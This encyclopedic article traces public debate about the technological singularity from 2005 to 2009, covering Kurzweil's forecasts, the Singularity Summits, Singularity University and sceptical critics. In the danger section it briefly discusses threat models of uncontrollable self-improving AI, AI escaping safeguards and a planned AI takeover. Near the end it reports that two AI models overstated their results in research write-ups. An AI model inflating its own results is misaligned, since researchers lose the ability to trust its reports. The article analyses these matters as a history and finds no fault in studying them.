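# Public debate about the technological singularity, 2005–2009

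## How the singularity reached a wide public

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change so fast or so deep that past trends no longer help predict the future. For decades the idea circulated mainly among science-fiction writers and on a few small mailing lists, but between 2005 and 2009 it reached a much larger audience. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, which put the event at about 2045. An annual conference, the Singularity Summit, began in California, and Singularity University opened on a NASA campus with Google's support. Some speakers at the conference thought self-improving machines could be a disaster, while many engineers and computer scientists thought the idea of a singularity was fanciful.

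### What the word meant

The core of the idea is an argument that the British statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is an intellectual task, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century, and he called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The argument has a gap, because Good assumed that the chain of improvements would not slow down. It would slow down if each improvement were harder than the last, which is possible even if each machine is a better designer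 than its makers.

The popular name came from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. He took the word from John von Neumann in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that a NASA research centre co-sponsored. Von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of ever-faster technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge suspected that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered an intellect greater than ours essential. He saw four ways to get one: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so together with its users, a very close link between a person and a machine, or a biological improvement of the brain. He argued that people would then have to discard their old models of the world.

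Vinge also gave a date range, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030," he wrote. If the singularity was not going to happen, he wrote, hardware performance curves would begin to flatten early in the 2000s, because nobody had managed to automate the design work needed for further gains.

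The period in which Vinge expected the singularity began in 2005, the year Kurzweil's book came out. By then people were using the word more loosely. Kurzweil used it for a future period in which technology changes so quickly, and with such deep effects, that human life is permanently altered. His definition covers medicine and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) as well as thinking machines. Newspapers sometimes used the word to mean little more than a date after which forecasts go badly wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky was a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit founded in 2000 to work on safe AI. At the 2007 conference, he gave a talk on the "three major schools of thought" that shared the term.

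### The reception of Kurzweil's book

Viking published the 652-page *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, and leading newspapers reviewed it warmly. Most of the praise still quoted comes from the publisher's own selection, Penguin Random House's *Praise for The Singularity Is Near*. In that selection, Businessweek calls the book "Really, really out there. Delightfully so." Janet Maslin of the New York Times calls it "startling in scope and bravado", which expresses admiration but not agreement.

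The selection also quotes the words "A pleasure to read" from the Wall Street Journal. In the full review, *Here It Comes* (2005), that phrase describes only Kurzweil's replies to Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist who had argued that molecule-building robots were impossible. Using the phrase out of context is underhanded, though it hardly misrepresents the reviewer's mood. The reviewer calls Kurzweil's analysis "closely argued", finds his plea for safeguards persuasive, and considers his warnings about engineered germs and hostile AI more credible because they come from an optimist.

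It is hard to say how many copies the book sold. Its own website calls it a New York Times best seller, and the publicity for the first conference, which Kurzweil's web company co-sponsored, also calls it "best-selling", but neither gives a sales total or a position on the list.

The ranking of Kurzweil's book among bloggers has better support. At the end of 2005 the New York Times ran an automated survey of 5,000 heavily visited blogs and listed the twenty books they mentioned most. The book's own site advertises thirteenth place, and the copy of the list on Kurzweil's press site, The New York Times' *The most blogged-about books* (2005), puts it there, between *The Wisdom of Crowds* and Orwell's *1984*. Two bloggers with no stake in the matter confirm this in part. Marginal Revolution's *What were the most blogged about books in 2005?* (2005) has *The Wisdom of Crowds* at number twelve,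 and Kottke, in *Blog search still sucks (a little)*, confirms that Kurzweil's book made the top twenty. Kottke was mainly criticizing the survey, which had missed his mentions of Kurzweil's book and seven others from the list on his own widely read site. The top book, *Freakonomics*, was cited by only 125 blogs, and Kurzweil's by fewer.

Some bloggers wrote serious reviews. The economist John Quiggin, signing himself John Q (2005), posted *Singularity draft review* and thanked his readers for comments that would improve it. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005) thought the book was good but complained that it dealt far less thoroughly with the dangers of AI than with those of genetic engineering and nanotechnology. This complaint soon became common.

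### The Singularity Summits

The first Singularity Summit took place in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium on 13 May 2006, and admission was free. According to the Singularity Institute's press release, *Singularity Summit At Stanford Explores Future Of 'Superintelligence'* (2006), Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches about people and computers, hosted the event. The co-sponsors included the Institute, Kurzweil's website, a student transhumanist group and Clarium Capital, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel's hedge fund.

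Accounts differ on who organised the summit. *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, described the Institute as the principal driving force. Tyler Emerson, the Institute's director, replied that this was only partly accurate and that Stanford was the organiser. Yet the event's publicist later credited Emerson with leading the effort alongside Kurzweil, and MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the Institute's later history of the conference, names the Institute, Kurzweil and Thiel as founders. Stanford probably provided the venue and much of the credibility, while singularity enthusiasts did the organising.

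The organizers of the Singularity Summit at Stanford invited critics as well as supporters. In their press release, they promised a range of thinkers and acknowledged that some people found the singularity unlikely or dangerous. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, gave a talk titled "Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario". The environmental writer Bill McKibben, appearing from Maine as a life-size projection, objected to the pursuit of immortality. Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* gives the publicist's attendance figures, which were more than 1,800 seats filled and another 1,000 people on the waiting list. One account in the roundup includes a complaint that the loudest applause went to the speakers with "the most reactionary views", so evidently not everyone in the audience was a convert.

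The summit moved to San Francisco in 2007, where the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave a talk titled "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event", and to San Jose on 25 October 2008. The San Jose programme included the most establishment figure yet, Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner. According to the advance notice, KurzweilAI's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), Rattner expected the gap between humans and machines to close by 2050. His talk was more down to earth. David Wood, who attended, reported in *The Singularity will go mainstream* (2008) that Rattner listed the engineering advances that should keep Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, going until at least 2020. Vinge also attended and stuck to 2030, "barring major human disasters". Wood left convinced that within a few years a long-term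 business plan with no section on the singularity would look incompetent.

The October 2009 summit took place at the 92nd Street Y in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, a report for Forbes, counted more than 800 people there. Two hedge-fund managers had flown in from London because they considered the singularity vital to their long-term investments. The audience was less than half the size of Stanford's, but the Stanford event was free and held on a Saturday on a Silicon Valley campus, so the two attendance figures are not equivalent measures of interest.

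### Singularity University

Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, who ran the X Prize Foundation and its technology contests, meanwhile set up a school called Singularity University. Its founding meeting took place on 20 September 2008 at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, in some secrecy according to the blog Rough Type. The school was announced publicly at the TED conference in Long Beach in February 2009. The launch release, reprinted as SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (2009), described a nine-week summer course for graduates across ten fields, from biotechnology and AI to law and finance, with shorter programmes for executives. Google was the first "corporate founder". Scientific American's *Singularity University* reported that some 40 students would attend that summer's first class and that the school hoped for 120 the next year.

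Singularity University taught future leaders and managers about fast-moving technologies. It was not a university in the usual sense, and Gelles (2009) noted in the Financial Times that it would have no accreditation. It was also separate from the Singularity Institute, which raised money for research on making advanced AI safe. The two were easy to confuse because Kurzweil was involved with both the school and the Institute's summits.

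The press read the launch as an endorsement. Gelles wrote that Google and NASA were "throwing their weight behind" the school and that this showed the "growing mainstream acceptance" of Kurzweil's views, including the claim that AI would surpass people before mid-century. *Singularity University* (Cowing, 2009), on the independent site NASA Watch, collected the day's headlines, in which the phrase "Google and Nasa back" recurs. The school's own blog used similar wording, citing "significant backing from Google and NASA" (Singularity University, 2009).

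NASA played a smaller part in Singularity University than Google did. The agency leased the school space in its research park. Its press release, NASA (2009), at first listed the director of Ames, Pete Worden, among the founders. NASA then added a clarification that Worden had hosted the founding conference and offered advice, and that no NASA employee had a role in running the school or a financial interest in it. According to an archived encyclopedia article, *Singularity University*, Google gave the school a grant of $1.5 million a year, which it later ended. The Financial Times also named Google's co-founder Larry Page as a backer. Google's statement at the launch praised the study of "exponentially growing technologies" and their use against the world's problems, but it did not mention machines overtaking people, so the company's funding does not imply a view on the singularity predicted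 for 2045.

The science journalist John Horgan later argued more bluntly in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* that he knew smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists too, and their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible.

The confusion over names ended in December 2012, when Singularity University bought the summit and the Singularity Institute's brand. The Institute promised to rename itself and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Singularity University (2012) quotes the Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, explaining that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser told supporters that twelve years of movement-building had succeeded "Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The Institute's list of summits ends in 2012. The school still operates. Singularity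 University (2025) reported that it announced online courses in August 2025, and Singularity University's *April 2026 Cohort* offered a five-day executive programme at a hotel in Mountain View for $15,900.

### How much public interest was there?

The numbers so far describe a devoted audience and are little guide to anyone else's interest. Full halls at Stanford and in New York show that one to two thousand people in two rich, technical cities would give up a day or a weekend to the subject. Headlines about Google and NASA show that editors found the story attractive, probably in part because of those two names.

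Press coverage over time is a better measure. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three people to rate each one for relevance, for optimism or pessimism, and for particular hopes and fears. They then calculated the share of each year's articles that discussed AI. That share was lowest in 1995 and began to rise sharply only in late 2009, four years after Kurzweil's book.

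Fast and Horvitz say the cause of that rise is unclear. They note that it followed a revival of neural networks, the technique behind most later AI, and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California, which was part of a study Horvitz had started. Their sample of the keywords most closely tied to AI coverage in 2005–2009 includes search engines, voice recognition, GPS and games. "Doomsday" appears in the sample for 2010–2015. Fear of losing control of AI appears in only 231 passages over the thirty years. The data come from one newspaper, and the search would have missed an article on Kurzweil that used none of the three terms. Still, if the singularity had caught the general public's attention in 2006 or 2007, there should be some trace of it in this newspaper, which had reviewed Kurzweil's book and ranked it among the most blogged-about of its year.

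Pollsters seem never to have asked a representative sample about the singularity between 2005 and 2009. The nearest thing is KDnuggets' *Singularity* (2009), an August 2009 reader vote on a website for data-mining specialists. Of the 144 people who answered, 42% said machines would never become smarter than humans. Another 44% said it would happen and that banning research could not stop it, 10% expected friendly machines, and 4% wanted some AI research banned at once. In total, 58% of this self-selected group expected machines to overtake people. Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, gave Forbes a very different impression two months later, saying that nobody he worked with, there or elsewhere, had ever mentioned the subject.

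## The case for a near singularity, and the dispute over its dangers

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) calculated a date of 2045 for the singularity, mainly from the falling price of computing. Most of the steps are simple enough to check by hand.

### From S-curves to 2045

Kurzweil starts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2005 they were designing new ones on computers, which worked out many of the details. As computing gets cheaper, people also buy more of it and firms spend more on research, so the doubling itself speeds up. He estimates that the computing power a dollar buys took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years in the middle and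 about one year by 2005.

No single technology can sustain exponential growth. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then slowly again as engineers reach the method's limits. Kurzweil claims that a replacement arrives in time. In the 1950s, engineers shrank the vacuum tube as far as they could, and by then the transistor already had a market in portable radios. He counted five such methods of computing, from electromechanical calculators to the integrated circuit, and expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to be the sixth. Together, the successive S-curves form one long exponential. This is a fair description of a century of computing, but it doesn't guarantee that a sixth method will be ready when the fifth reaches its limit.

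Kurzweil next needed to estimate how much computing a brain does. The roboticist Hans Moravec had started from the retina, which detects edges and motion about ten million times a second. Moravec judged from his work on robot vision that a computer needs about a hundred instructions to match each detection, or a billion a second in all. The brain weighs some 75,000 times as much as the retinal tissue that does this work, so scaling up gives roughly 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) instructions a second. Similar estimates from models of hearing and of the cerebellum came out at 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Kurzweil rounded up to 10¹⁶ to be safe. The estimates agree well, but they all assume that the rest of the brain is no harder to imitate, gram for gram or neuron for neuron, than the few parts researchers had already modelled.

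A personal computer of 2005 could do about 10⁹ calculations a second. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2025 on the trend alone, or by about 2020 with special-purpose chips and idle computers on the internet. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010 and the software to take until the mid-2020s. He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge conversing by text could not tell it from a person.

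In this scheme, the singularity comes after human-level AI. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the remaining steps of the argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations a second, and the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion lots of $1,000, so each year's new machines add 10²⁶ calculations a second. Kurzweil gives the same figure for all human brains together (ten billion people at 10¹⁶ each). By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations a second, and a year's new machines have a billion times the capacity of the human race. Kurzweil put the singularity there. AI Impacts saw no particular reason for choosing a billionfold, or for thinking that the machines of the early 2030s would not cause a profound disruption on their own.

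The calculation also assumes that the doubling time keeps shrinking. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about thirty doublings, and fitting them between the early 2030s and 2045 requires a doubling about every five months. At one doubling a year, the same growth would last until the early 2060s. The 2045 date therefore depends heavily on this assumption, which is much bolder than Moore's law.

Kurzweil answered doubts about the estimate of the brain's computing power by arguing that even a large error would cause only a short delay, because computing power grows exponentially. If 10¹⁶ is a thousand times too low, computers must double in power ten more times, which multiplies their power by 1,024. His own figures for the delay assume that the doublings get faster.

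| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Extra doublings | Kurzweil's delay | Delay at one doubling a year | Delay at one doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1 million | 20 | 15 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 1 billion | 30 | 21 years | 30 years | 60 years |

He is right about the thousandfold error at either pace, because it would delay the singularity by a decade or two. A millionfold error with doubling every two years would delay it until 2085, which few readers in 2005 would have called near.

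### From hardware to intelligence

A machine as powerful as a brain still needs a program. Kurzweil agreed, calling hardware "necessary but not sufficient" in a passage that AI Impacts quotes.

He expected the program to come from studying the brain. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and neuroscientists were turning the data into working models soon after they got it. By his count they had modelled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and he expected them to understand the rest within two decades. He also argued that the brain's design must be fairly compact. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, or 30 to 100 million after compression, which is far too little to specify each of the brain's hundred trillion connections, so the genes must contain a much shorter set of instructions, and chance and experience fill in the detail.

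The genome argument limits how much information is needed to specify the brain, but doesn't help us understand that information. The scanning argument is weaker, because twice as much data need not bring twice as much understanding. AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil claims this understanding is growing fast in some sense, but never measures it in years or compares it with the hardware. His forecast for 2029 thus combines a well-measured trend in chips with a hope about neuroscience, and the trend doesn't show that enough hardware yields intelligence.

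The rest of Kurzweil's argument is easier to believe, though, if one accepts his claims about software. Machines could copy skills from one another in moments, and they could read and rewrite their own programs, which would create the cycle of self-improvement that Good had described in 1965. Kurzweil imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, for whom a year would be like a millennium. They would still have to wait for experiments to finish and factories to be built, so a year of their work might not produce a thousand years of technological progress.

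### Vinge's takeoff and Hanson's growth jumps

In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum devoted an issue to the singularity. Two of its contributors, Vinge and the economist Robin Hanson, made cases for it that did not depend on Kurzweil's graphs.

Vinge's essay "Signs of the Singularity" lists five routes to the singularity. According to Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he thought any of them could succeed by 2030. Four closely match the routes in his 1993 paper. The fifth is "Digital Gaia", in which the network of tiny processors embedded in everyday objects becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. Because there are several routes, the failure of one would not rule out a singularity.

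He also thought the change might be a hard takeoff, in which a research group tries one experiment after another until something works, and the result transforms the world "in just a matter of hours". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) had instead listed Kurzweil under soft takeoffs, which last for years and have no agreed beginning or end. He had little evidence for a hard takeoff. He cited the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet within minutes in 2003, and the rise of early humans, who could change things far faster than other animals. But the worm only copied itself without improving, and early humans took many thousands of years to remake the world.

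In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson argued from economic history, which he divided into eras of steady growth. The hunter-gatherer population doubled about every 250,000 years, and the farming population about every 900. Since the Industrial Revolution, world output has come to double about every 15 years. Each transition between eras took less time than a single doubling had taken before it, and each multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 250. Hanson wrote that another such transition would leave the economy doubling in "a week to a month".

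Hanson's arithmetic is wrong. Dividing a doubling time of 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. To double every week, the economy would have to grow nearly 800 times faster. His date is also too early. He counts ten doublings so far in the industrial era and suggests that it might last for 16, as the era of brain growth did before humans appeared. Six more doublings at 15 years each would take almost until 2100, but he writes 2075. These errors do little harm to his main idea, since an economy that doubled every three months would still be very strange. The small number of cases is a bigger weakness. Hanson has reasonable evidence for two jumps, and he says the record becomes more speculative the further back he looks.

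Hanson then asked what could cause another jump. Most inventions can't, because each industry is only a small part of the economy. Labour is the exception, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. A machine that could replace a trained worker and that firms could copy by the million would end the one shortage that affects everything. He guessed that the best chance of getting such a machine within a century was whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in fine detail, modelling how each type of neuron part responds to signals, and running the model on a computer. The first might cost billions of dollars and the millionth a few thousand. Nobody would need a theory of intelligence to do this, and the copy wouldn't have to be any cleverer than the original.

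Hanson's data count against Kurzweil's claim that the rate of technical progress had been doubling every decade. World growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, and Hanson saw little sign that innovation had been speeding up.

### Three claims under one name

On his blog, Hanson said that reading the whole issue saddened him, because opponents hardly ever engaged with each other and only Vinge had answered the other writers directly. He also noted that the magazine's version of his opening was bolder than his last draft, in which he wrote only that a great discontinuity "may follow". Opponents failed to engage partly because they were defending and attacking different things.

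In a post for the blog of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2007) separated three schools of thought about the singularity and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one. Kurzweil belongs to the Accelerating Change school. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to date the arrival of AI. Vinge represents the Event Horizon school. Its core claim is that minds better than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. In the strong version, nobody can predict that future at all, just as nobody can predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing as well as it does.

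Good and Yudkowsky belong to the Intelligence Explosion school, whose core claim is Good's idea that minds can design better minds, which then design still better ones. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so the process runs away like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement led to only 0.9 of another on average, a single breakthrough would produce ten improvements in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), and the process would die out. If the average is above one, it continues until it meets a physical limit.

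Yudkowsky wrote that the core claims support each other but the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, Kurzweil forecasts in his book that $1,000 will buy 10⁴² calculations a second by 2080, 35 years after his date for the singularity. The strong Event Horizon claim implies that nobody can know this, and the strong Intelligence Explosion claim implies that it would happen much sooner. Evidence for one school therefore may not support another. An end to improvements in chips would not refute the idea of an intelligence explosion, and Hanson's economy could double every month without any machine being smarter than a person.

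### The dispute over danger

Kurzweil devoted a chapter to the dangers. He considered microscopic robots that escape and copy themselves every hundred seconds. In principle they could consume all living matter after 130 doublings, or about three and a half hours, although their slow travel would stretch this to weeks. If they first spread thinly around the world unnoticed, the final stage would take ninety minutes. His many proposals for defending against engineered germs and runaway robots included heavy spending on antiviral drugs, random blood tests to catch new pathogens, robots that cannot replicate without codes from a secure server, and eventually an "immune system" of defensive robots. He took some comfort from the fact that a largely unregulated industry had kept computer viruses down to a nuisance.

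He was far less forthcoming about AI. He considered hostile AI a greater threat than the robots and wrote that nothing could protect absolutely against it, because a greater intelligence will always get round a lesser one's measures. His best suggestion, which he admitted was vague, was to promote liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge now, and to let an open market develop AI in small steps, so that machines embedded in human bodies and institutions would take on human values.

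The book's invented dialogues express the worry better. A character called Ray expects the new intelligence to respect its biological heritage, much as people try to preserve the rain forest. Molly, a woman living in 2004, replies that this is just what she was afraid of. An admiring review on the website Fourmilab described the same weakness, saying that the outlook takes it on faith that beings with godlike powers will mean well.

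Hibbard, who had complained that the book neglected AI's dangers, disputed Kurzweil's reassurance that AI will reflect our values "because it will be us". He answered that it would be the wealthy and powerful first. Without regulation, he expected differences in intelligence between people to grow wider than the present gap between people and their pets, while everyone kept their competitive instincts. He pointed out that the same reasoning would excuse nuclear weapons from regulation, since "we" control those too. Kurzweil did not trust openness about germs either, and that same month he and the computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in the New York Times against publishing the genome of the 1918 flu virus.

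Hibbard's political argument is hard to answer, but his technical proposal is less satisfying. He wanted designers to build machines that have no wish to escape their safeguards, and to use those machines to catch any others that do. This states the goal well, but nobody knew how to achieve it in 2005, and the methods of 2026 are still imperfect.

Yudkowsky also thought that everything depended on the machine's goals. He argued that an AI able to rewrite itself could not be recalled, so its makers had to "get it right the first time". He had little hope of help from governments. Three days before the Stanford summit, Hibbard (2006), in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, protested that no speaker seemed likely to argue for regulation, and proposed adding James Hughes to do so. He described Yudkowsky as very clear about both the dangers and his contempt for regulation. It seemed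 to Hibbard that the Singularity Institute meant to build a friendly AI that would take over the world before governments could react, a plan he considered very unlikely to work. Although this is an opponent's summary, the two men did disagree about who should be entrusted with a machine they both feared.

McKibben wanted to halt further technological development. In his book *Enough*, he compared technology to beer, saying that one or two do you good but you will regret eight. Kurzweil replied that the comparison ignores all the suffering that further advances could relieve. He argued that only a worldwide totalitarian state could enforce a general halt, and that even then the work would continue underground, while the responsible researchers who might have built defences would lack the tools to do so. But he accepted narrow restrictions, such as the pause that biologists observed on gene-splicing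 in the 1970s. Hibbard also thought a total ban impossible, since no one could persuade every government to adopt it.

Kurzweil's point about defenders works well for germs, because the knowledge that produces a vaccine doesn't have to produce a plague, but it works badly for AI. He said that lesser minds can't contain a greater one. If so, the only adequate defence is another AI at least as clever, and somebody has to make that one safe first.

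Hanson was the calmest of them. He observed in IEEE Spectrum that wars break out between separate nations and ethnic groups, but never between tall and short people, who trade with and marry each other. He thought robots that were well integrated into the economy would likewise be unlikely to exterminate anyone. He worried more that wages would fall too low for most people to live on if machines took over every task, although a small share of the new wealth would keep everyone comfortable. The comparison with tall and short people suits the copies of human minds that Hanson expected, but it is much less reassuring if the machines are built some other way.

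### The forecasts in late 2026

Kurzweil has not changed his predicted dates. According to the publisher's description of his later book, he predicts that AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade and that by 2045 people will connect their brains to it and become a million times more intelligent. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, also kept his window of 2005 to 2030, which has four years left.

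Kurzweil's hardware forecasts have a mixed record. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2011, close to the date he gave for supercomputers. His forecast of the same speed for $1,000 is late. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a $699 graphics card released in 2020, does about 3 × 10¹³ calculations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is less than 1/200 of the speed per dollar he predicted. He also expected the 2020s to bring cheap factories that can make almost any product from raw materials, but these don't exist.

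He was roughly right about when the software would arrive but wrong about where it would come from. Neuroscientists are nowhere near a detailed understanding of every region of the brain. Engineers built the leading systems of 2026 by training artificial neural networks, which resemble the brain only loosely, on huge quantities of text and then on tasks with checkable answers. These systems often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. It is less clear whether they will match people across the board by 2029. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. The median expert answered 2050, though for a much higher standard than the Turing test.

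Hanson's expectation has fared worse. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and world output shows no sign of doubling in months. AI became useful without emulation, through an approach closer to one he mentioned but thought unlikely to work soon, in which a machine learns enough to read and absorb everything people have written. He associated that idea with Cyc, a database of common-sense facts entered mostly by hand, whereas modern systems learn from the text itself.

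An intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up AI research, and the evidence that it does is mixed. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate the cost halves nearly four times a year, compared with the one halving Kurzweil expected, but the estimate does not separate AI's contribution from people's.

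Direct tests have been less impressive. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. They overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

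AI already does much of the labour of research, but people still supply most of the good ideas. Yudkowsky's chain reaction requires each improvement to lead to more than one further improvement, and nobody has shown that this happens without human help. However, the two models that did worst in Epoch AI's test already have stronger successors.

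## The sceptics' case in IEEE Spectrum and the press

Kurzweil's forecast drew on the work of chip engineers and brain scientists, and some of his sharpest critics came from those fields. Several of them wrote for the June 2008 special issue of IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Other critics, such as Quiggin and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published their objections on blogs.

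### The June 2008 issue

In *Waiting for the Rapture*, his introduction to the issue, IEEE Spectrum's executive editor Glenn Zorpette complained that other science journalists had produced a "drumbeat of respectful and essentially credulous articles". He thought editors who would be ashamed to run a story about UFOs felt safe covering the singularity because some believers had impressive careers, though usually in fields unrelated to biology. He wanted a real argument, so he invited half a dozen people with a record in the relevant subjects to contribute, most of whom had never publicly taken a side.

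The issue leaned heavily against the singularity. Horgan wrote about the brain, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann about technological progress and Richard Jones about nanotechnology, all as opponents. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi and the roboticist Rodney Brooks took positions in between. Hanson described an economy of copied minds, and Vinge wrote the closing piece. The issue also included a scorecard of "true believers, atheists, and agnostics", according to Nanowerk's announcement, *The singularity* (2008). Zorpette was hardly neutral himself, writing that the emperor had no clothes.

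The editors sometimes made the criticism sound harsher than it was. They wrote in the contents list that tiny robots for repairing the body "violate the laws of physics". Jones was more careful in the essay, which Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* quotes at length. He explained that at the scale of a cell, water behaves like thick molasses, molecules constantly batter everything, and surfaces stick together. Rigid machines might therefore work only in a cold vacuum, where they would be of little use. Jones expected working nanomachines to resemble living cells, and had written in an earlier book that he did not think the rigid kind broke any physical law.

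The magazine also asked prominent technologists and scientists for their opinions. Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity* (2008), a set of edited extracts from the issue, includes ten of their answers. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the most hostile answer: "There is not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity." He recalled the domed cities, jet packs and nuclear-powered cars that futurists had promised when he was a child, and said that processing power was not "pixie dust".

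Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel after whom Moore's law is named, also thought the singularity unlikely, "at least for a long time". In his answer, which Future Timeline's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023)* (2023) reprints, he admitted that he didn't know why he felt that way. He pointed out that evolution gave people hands and bodies as well as intellects, and he could not see how machines would catch up physically even if they became cleverer than us.

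Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, expected machines to become more intelligent than people but did not expect runaway growth. He argued that intelligence depends largely on experience and training, and that exponential growth always runs short of resources. T. J. Rodgers, who ran a chip company, said that if singularities existed we would have seen one by now, although the singularity was a forecast about the future. Three of the ten were more favourable. John Casti, who builds simulations of human systems, thought the idea scientifically sound and questioned only the timing. Gordon Bell of Microsoft basically supported it but had trouble seeing the individual steps, and the engineer Jim Fruchterman thought a major shift in the rate of change was plausible. The editors chose whom to ask, so the answers can't show what engineers in general believed.

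Despite the criticism in the issue, KurzweilAI listed both Horgan and Zorpette among the speakers for the Singularity Summit that October.

### Forecasts and the fear of death

The science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod called the singularity "the rapture for nerds", after the belief of some Christians that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. Horgan repeated the joke in his conclusion, which Thinking as Hobby's *IEEE on The Singularity* (2008) quotes. He meant it seriously, as he considered the singularity a religious vision born of a yearning for transcendence. He thought engineers should work on poverty, disease and climate change instead. In a 2009 essay quoted by Scientific American, he called the singularity "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science".

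Zorpette used the comparison to question the believers' dates. He wrote that most philosophers who had considered the matter accepted that a machine could in principle do everything a brain does, including being conscious. But a conscious computer built 400 years from now would not help someone afraid of dying. He noticed that believers predicted an extraordinary series of inventions just soon enough to save their own lives, and he took this as a sign that they had based their dates on hope.

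Kevin Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published in The Technium, describes a 1993 talk by Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT. She had collected public predictions of mind uploading and found that each person expected it at about the time they would turn seventy. Maes didn't keep the data. Kelly gathered a new set of singularity forecasts, but they support the pattern only weakly, because the event came before the forecaster's death in just half of them, even when he assumed that everyone lived to 100.

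Later tests on larger samples went against the theory, at least for AI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) compared 55 forecasts of human-level AI with estimates of each forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced a different finding in that paper, about experts and amateurs, to a spreadsheet mistake. But AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* used another method on a later version of the data and reached the same conclusion about the theory. If people timed their forecasts to save themselves, older people would predict a much shorter wait, though the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, or practically zero.

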